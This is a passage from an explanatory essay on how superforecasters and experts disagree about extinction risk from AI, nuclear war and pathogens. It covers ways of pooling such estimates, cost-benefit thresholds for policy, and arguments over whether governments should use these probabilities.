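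*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* pools the forecasts of superforecasters and experts, converts them to annual risks and leaves out anyone who answered zero. Most of those were superforecasters, who gave six of the seven zeros for AI and eight of the ten for nuclear war. (A zero has no logarithm, so the sum cannot include it.)

| Annual extinction risk, all participants | AI | Nuclear war | AI relative to nuclear war |
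|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | 0.000009% | 0.13 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10 |
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 0.0517% | 11 |

The median and mean risk estimates are six to ten times higher for AI than for nuclear war, but at the sceptical end, the 5th percentile, the estimate for nuclear war is higher. The people at the 5th percentile may be different for each risk, so these rows do not show any one person's ratio between the two.

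We can roughly estimate how much those personal ratios might vary by assuming that the logarithms of the forecasts follow bell curves, with the spreads in the table, and that the correlation between people's answers on AI and on nuclear war is 0.8. The middle 90% of people would then range from those who put the risk from nuclear war at about six times the risk from AI to those who put the risk from AI at nearly 600 times the risk from nuclear war. About one person in six would rank nuclear war first. Taking ratios removes much of the disagreement, since the 95th percentile for AI alone is nearly half a million times the 5th, but it still leaves a factor of about 3,000. Even a perfect correlation would leave a factor of about 85, because people's answers vary more on AI than on nuclear war.

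### Why relative judgments might survive

Forecasters probably judge the relative sizes of risks better than their absolute probabilities. Nobody has experience of probabilities like 0.01%, and in the XPT's public survey, changing the question's format and examples moved the median answer by a factor of about a million. If such an error multiplies all of someone's answers by the same factor, it cancels out of the ratios between them. A general outlook that raises or lowers all of someone's answers together also cancels out, and the correlation between participants' forecasts of different risks suggests that many of them had such an outlook.

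Some risks also rank in the same order whoever makes the estimates. Every group of participants thought human-made dangers much more likely than natural ones to cause extinction. Compared with the pooled median for natural causes other than disease, the median for nuclear war is about 20 times as high and the median for AI about 200 times as high. The philosopher Toby Ord, who gave much higher figures than the superforecasters for AI and engineered pathogens, puts the risk from nuclear war at ten times the natural risks. Superforecasters and biorisk experts both thought engineered pathogens more likely than natural ones to cause extinction, though the ratio was 5.6 for the superforecasters and 100 for the experts.

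Superforecasters, the specialists and Ord also all rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction by 2100, and the order is the same in the pooled medians. Someone who cares only about extinction this century and has to choose one danger to work on gets the same answer from all of these sources. The evidence for the order is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any of the probabilities.

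Agreement on the ratios between risks helps only with choosing among those risks. If every forecast were seven times as high, the best way to divide a fixed budget for preventing extinction might stay the same, but the case for moving money from malaria nets into that budget would be seven times as strong.

### Why they might not

The decomposition works well only when the remainders are small, and Ord's estimates show how large they can be. Ord gives 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of 100 to 1, which is about 20 times the superforecasters' ratio. Hadshar reports that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural risks, though not on their absolute size, but this is about right only for nuclear war and natural risks.

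| Comparison | Superforecasters | XPT specialists | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to nuclear war | 5.1 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| AI to engineered pathogens | 38 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Engineered pathogens to nuclear war | 1 to 7.4 | 1.8 to 1 | 33 to 1 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord's gap with the superforecasters also varies widely by risk, with estimates 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pathogens, but only 1.4 times theirs for nuclear war. They therefore differ by a factor of about 250 on how the risk from engineered pathogens compares with the risk from nuclear war. That is larger than the XPT's hundredfold gap on pathogens, which was the widest between its two groups for 2100. In this case, comparing risks by their ratio increases the disagreement.

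Other estimates also differ on how biological risk compares with AI risk. Williams lists several estimates of the risk of extinction from biological causes, and most of their sources also gave a figure for AI. Ord and the XPT's specialists both put AI risk at about three times biological risk, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) put it at 2.4 times. The ratio was about 11 on Metaculus and 32 among the XPT's superforecasters. The three lowest ratios come from people who had studied extinction or whom FRI had recruited partly through organisations that study it. Their ratios may be similar because they share knowledge that superforecasters lack, or because they have read the same books.

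Mistakes about particular subjects do not cancel when two risks are compared. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups in the XPT underestimated short-run progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Because these errors were in opposite directions, they would have added up in a comparison of the two fields.

New facts about one danger can also change the ratios. When forecasters assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled. If their nuclear forecasts had stayed the same, the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk would have risen from 3 to 14 for superforecasters and from about 4 to 11 for experts. Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022, so their old ratio is probably out of date even if their opinion of nuclear war has not changed.

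Their nuclear forecasts might have changed, however. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants were unsure how transformative AI would affect nuclear war. An AI system might also design or release a pathogen. People who count that as an AI risk will give different ratios from those who count it as a biological risk, even if they imagine the same future.

The case against relying on relative judgments is stronger than the case for it when the risk is engineered pathogens, because their rank depends on a handful of specialists and changes from source to source. It is also stronger for AI and nuclear war as causes of catastrophe, because superforecasters and experts disagree about which is the greater risk, and experts put AI only slightly ahead. The ranking of AI and nuclear war as causes of extinction by 2100 is more reliable, but the ratio between the two risks ranges from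 5 to 100, which is too uncertain to determine how to divide a budget.

### How participants would have divided the money

Participants did not divide resources by probability alone. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000, then the time of 100 new researchers, and then $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that superforecasters in the final survey gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. That fits their view that nuclear war was the likelier catastrophe. They may have preferred AI for the extra $10,000 because they thought it was neglected, since governments already spend heavily on nuclear security. The two groups agreed that AI should get the largest share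 of the extra $10,000, even though their forecasts of AI extinction differed by a factor of eight.

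## How should anyone use two incompatible estimates?

At the end of FRI's 2023 follow-up, the sceptics' median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Someone making a decision about AI could trust one group, combine the two estimates, work through the decision with each in turn, or use neither.

### Trusting one group

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the XPT questions that have resolved, so neither group has a clearly better record to justify trusting it over the other.

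Some people still favor one group's estimates. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) puts the chance that the superforecasters are right, rather than the experts, at about 3 in 4. One of Clancy's reasons is that people who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower risk estimates. This is weak evidence, because familiarity with other superforecasters may explain the pattern.

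Participants who worried more about AI also worried more about other dangers. The third most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that natural events such as asteroid strikes would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. Clancy thinks pessimists are likely to choose to study catastrophes, but sees no reason why excessive optimists should do well in forecasting tournaments. One possible reason is that most of the disasters tournaments ask about don't happen, so people who underestimate rare dangers can build up good scores.

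Clancy also cites biosecurity specialists' forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and the lower ends to 1.23. Apparently only one attack took place. But if attacks happen independently and 2.75 was the correct expected number, there was still about a 24% chance of one or none. Clancy accepts that this evidence is scant.

Someone could also trust each group on a different part of the question. Experts did better at forecasting AI progress, so one might take their forecast of when AGI will arrive and the superforecasters' view of how dangerous it would be. But accepting the experts' timelines only raises the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from 0.225% to about 0.29%, so the answer still depends mostly on whom one trusts about the danger.

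### Combining the two estimates

The simplest way to combine two probabilities is to average them:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%

The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.017

That is a probability of about 1.7%, a sixth of the ordinary average. Researchers call the first method linear pooling and the second logarithmic pooling.

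The choice matters much less for everyday forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three models put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The average is 35%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 31%. The gap is much larger in relative terms when one of the probabilities is tiny. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that logarithmic pooling (the geometric mean of the odds) gives real weight to an expert's view that something is very unlikely, while linear pooling (the ordinary average) does not. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to about 0.17%.

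Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method gives the correct probability. Averaging is right when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the English or the American city, and the probability that the answer is yes is 30% for one and 80% for the other. The overall probability is then 55%. Averaging the two groups' estimates of AI risk would mean assuming that one group has the correct probability, the other adds no information, and each is equally likely to be the correct one.

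The geometric mean is right when both forecasters are relying on the same evidence. That cannot be the whole story here, because people who start with the same prior and interpret the same evidence correctly would give the same number. The geometric mean is also right when two forecasters have independent evidence, start from a prior of 50%, and both exaggerate by doubling the logarithm of their odds. If they did, the sceptics should have said about 3.4% and the concerned group 33%. Few people in either group would agree that they had exaggerated in this way.

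If the groups had independent evidence and had not exaggerated, the correct method would be to multiply their odds and divide by the odds of their shared prior, so that the prior is not counted twice. Neither kind of average would be right, and the correct result can lie well outside the range of the two estimates.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10.06% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% |
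| Independent evidence, shared prior of 50% | 0.03% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 1% | 2.9% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 0.1% | 23% |

With a prior of 0.1%, even the sceptics' 0.12% is slight evidence of a higher risk, so the combined estimate is higher than the concerned group's. But the two groups had read much of the same evidence and evidently did not share a prior, so these last three figures are no more trustworthy than the first two.

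### Which average is better?

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. One of its objections to the geometric mean is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The geometric mean also gives one unreliable forecaster unlimited influence, because a single forecast of zero makes the combined estimate zero. Seven XPT forecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero.

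The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because a single high estimate can dominate it. A reader of the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying.

Tests on real questions tend to favour the geometric mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which the geometric mean performed very well, and another reader of the essay reports that it consistently beats the ordinary average on Metaculus. The same reader's simulation suggests why. In it, experts watched the same events but stopped watching at different times. Those who watched longest usually gave the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean gives those forecasts more weight. There's no comparable reason to think that the AI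 sceptics gave 0.12% because they had seen later or better evidence than the concerned group.

Whichever average someone uses, they also have to decide how much weight to give each group.

| Weight on the concerned group | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% |

Someone who assumes that one of the two estimates is right, and is 90% sure it is the sceptics', should still put the risk at 2.1%, about 18 times the sceptics' figure.

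Taking the median of all participants hides this choice of weights. At the end of the follow-up, every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant, so the median of all 22 is halfway between the highest estimate among the sceptics, 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants, 2.4%. The median would have been different if FRI had invited twelve sceptics and ten concerned participants instead of eleven of each.

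### Working through a decision with each estimate

Clancy did this with the XPT's forecasts of biological risk, in a study of whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it may also bring forward a "time of perils" in which terrorists or states can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy compared the expected future with one in which science pauses for a year, which delays both the benefits and the danger.

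Leaving out extinction, Clancy estimates from the XPT that engineered pathogens would add 0.0021% a year to everyone's risk of death if the superforecasters are right, and 0.0385% if the experts are. Both figures are below the roughly 0.13% at which science would stop being worthwhile, so the 18-fold disagreement doesn't change the decision to fund it. In the more realistic of Clancy's two models, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are.

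Extinction changes this, because it would also destroy everything that might have come afterwards. Clancy puts the annual extinction risk during the time of perils at 1 in 625,000 using the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 4,375 using the experts'. An extra year of danger costs approximately

annual extinction risk × value of the long-run future

and science is worth speeding up if its ordinary benefits are larger than this. Clancy measures both in years of the whole world's present welfare. In the more realistic model, the benefits of a year of science come to about 0.030 years, or 11 days, on the superforecasters' numbers. The long-run future would therefore have to be worth about 0.030 × 625,000, or 19,000 years of present welfare, before a pause was better. On the experts' numbers the benefits are about 8 days and the future needs to be worth only 95 years. (The simpler model gives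 about 91,000 and 472 years.)

Many people would say that humanity's future is worth more than 95 years of present welfare but less than 19,000. For them, the decision depends on which group is right. The same is true of people who discount future welfare at between about 0.05% and 1.4% a year. Below that range, both groups' forecasts favour a pause, and above it neither group's do. The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommends 1.1% for the longest-run effects, which is within that range.

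Clancy nevertheless favours faster science. If the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that researchers have already made the discoveries terrorists would need, so that a pause would come too late, and a separate 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. Faster science is not worth the extinction risk if the experts are right and neither of these is true, which has about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%).

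Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance of being wrong may still be too high if the loss would be enormous. Even with a 75% weight on the superforecasters' figure, the ordinary average of the two extinction risks is about 1 in 17,000. At that risk, a pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 480 years, a threshold much closer to the experts' than to the superforecasters'. With the geometric mean, the threshold is about 5,000 years. Both figures leave out Clancy's other two doubts. Clancy declines to calculate an overall expected value, since it would mean extrapolating a model far beyond historical experience, and recommends speeding up science and reducing biological risk as separate goals.

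This approach shows where the disagreement matters, which a single combined number would hide. But when the two estimates lead to different decisions, someone still has to choose weights or find a policy that does reasonably well under both.

### Should governments use these numbers at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policymakers should not use such estimates for AI. They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction caused by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid strike from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones, but no such theory covers technological progress and politics. The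 third is to point to the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no record can show skill at judging very rare events.

They support this last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so it greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score it would take about a trillion.

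Those figures are so large mainly because few of the questions concern rare events and the forecasters answer different questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule, and about five of the events would happen. Researchers could therefore measure skill at forecasting rare events in general. But someone who forecasts rare floods or bank failures well may not forecast extinction well, so the objection about similar cases still stands.

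Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that an unexplained estimate of 10% is not one. They don't think combining forecasts helps, since the forecasters may all share the same bias. Shendruk (2026) says more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining forecasts turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number.

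But if the numbers are worthless, they can't show that the risk is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to be unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify given so much uncertainty, and that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom must justify doing so. Someone who thinks delay could be fatal may reasonably reject that principle.

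Karger defended explicit numbers in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. People at congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI already assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but they seldom say how large they think it is. With published forecasts as a starting point, someone can say they are much more worried than the experts and explain what the experts missed. Karger compared such forecasts to the regular surveys of economists' inflation forecasts, which began in the 1960s, though the comparison is imperfect because economists soon find out what inflation was. He conceded that policy-makers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation, and that there is less evidence that subjective forecasts of extinction risk are useful than that weather or economic models are.

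Harford doubts that exchanging estimates of doom is a good way to start a serious conversation. People also make predictions to attract attention or improve their reputations, and even an accurate forecast may answer the wrong question. Harford describes a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, which mattered far more to the company. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of extinction would still not know which AI systems to regulate, or how. This is a good argument against discussing only the headline number, but a weaker one against studies such as the XPT, which also collected participants' reasons and their forecasts of intermediate events.

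Cotra has more sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who are equally worried about AI do. Courts exclude hearsay even when it is informative, and science has similarly strict rules about evidence. Cotra expects that governments that relaxed those rules would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully. But AI may change too fast for the rules to work. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow programmers down. When it tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Cotra hopes that researchers can still agree on enough facts to justify serious technical standards. Governments would then have a basis for acting without choosing between the estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

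### When does the gap make no difference?

Governments could not choose a policy from the probability of extinction alone, even if it were perfectly reliable. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, they also need to know how much an action would change the risk. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity may be close to zero because people would divert it, but that is no reason to stop preparing to divert one.

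Suppose a policy would remove a fraction *f* of a risk *p*. If the disaster would cause a loss *L* and the policy costs *C*, the policy is worth its cost when

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

The risk therefore has to be greater than *C* / (*f* × *L*). Two estimates lead to different decisions only if this threshold lies between them.

This example uses invented costs for policies that would each remove 1% of the risk of human extinction from AI. It includes only the eight billion people alive today, with each life valued at $1 million. In the XPT, the median estimates of this risk by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

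| Cost of policy | Risk needed to justify it | Superforecasters' 0.38% | Experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0125% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | 1.25% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $5 trillion | 6.25% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Only the case for the trillion-dollar policy depends on which group is right. Combining the estimates would not settle it, because their arithmetic mean is 1.7%, which is above that policy's threshold, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%, which is below it. Counting future generations would lower all the thresholds, and assuming less effective policies would raise them.

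A policy that passes this test on both estimates may still be a poor use of money. The $10 billion policy would save an expected 304,000 lives or so on the superforecasters' figure (about $33,000 per life) and 2.4 million on the experts' (about $4,200 per life). If a charity could save a life for $5,000, the policy would be the better choice only on the experts' figure. A government that can afford to fund both the policy and the charity may not need to resolve the disagreement, but a foundation with a fixed budget usually does.

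The groups' views on timing also matter. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years, so research that would still be useful in a century could appeal to both sides. An expensive emergency measure that would protect people only for the next 20 years is much harder to justify to someone who expects most of the danger to come later.
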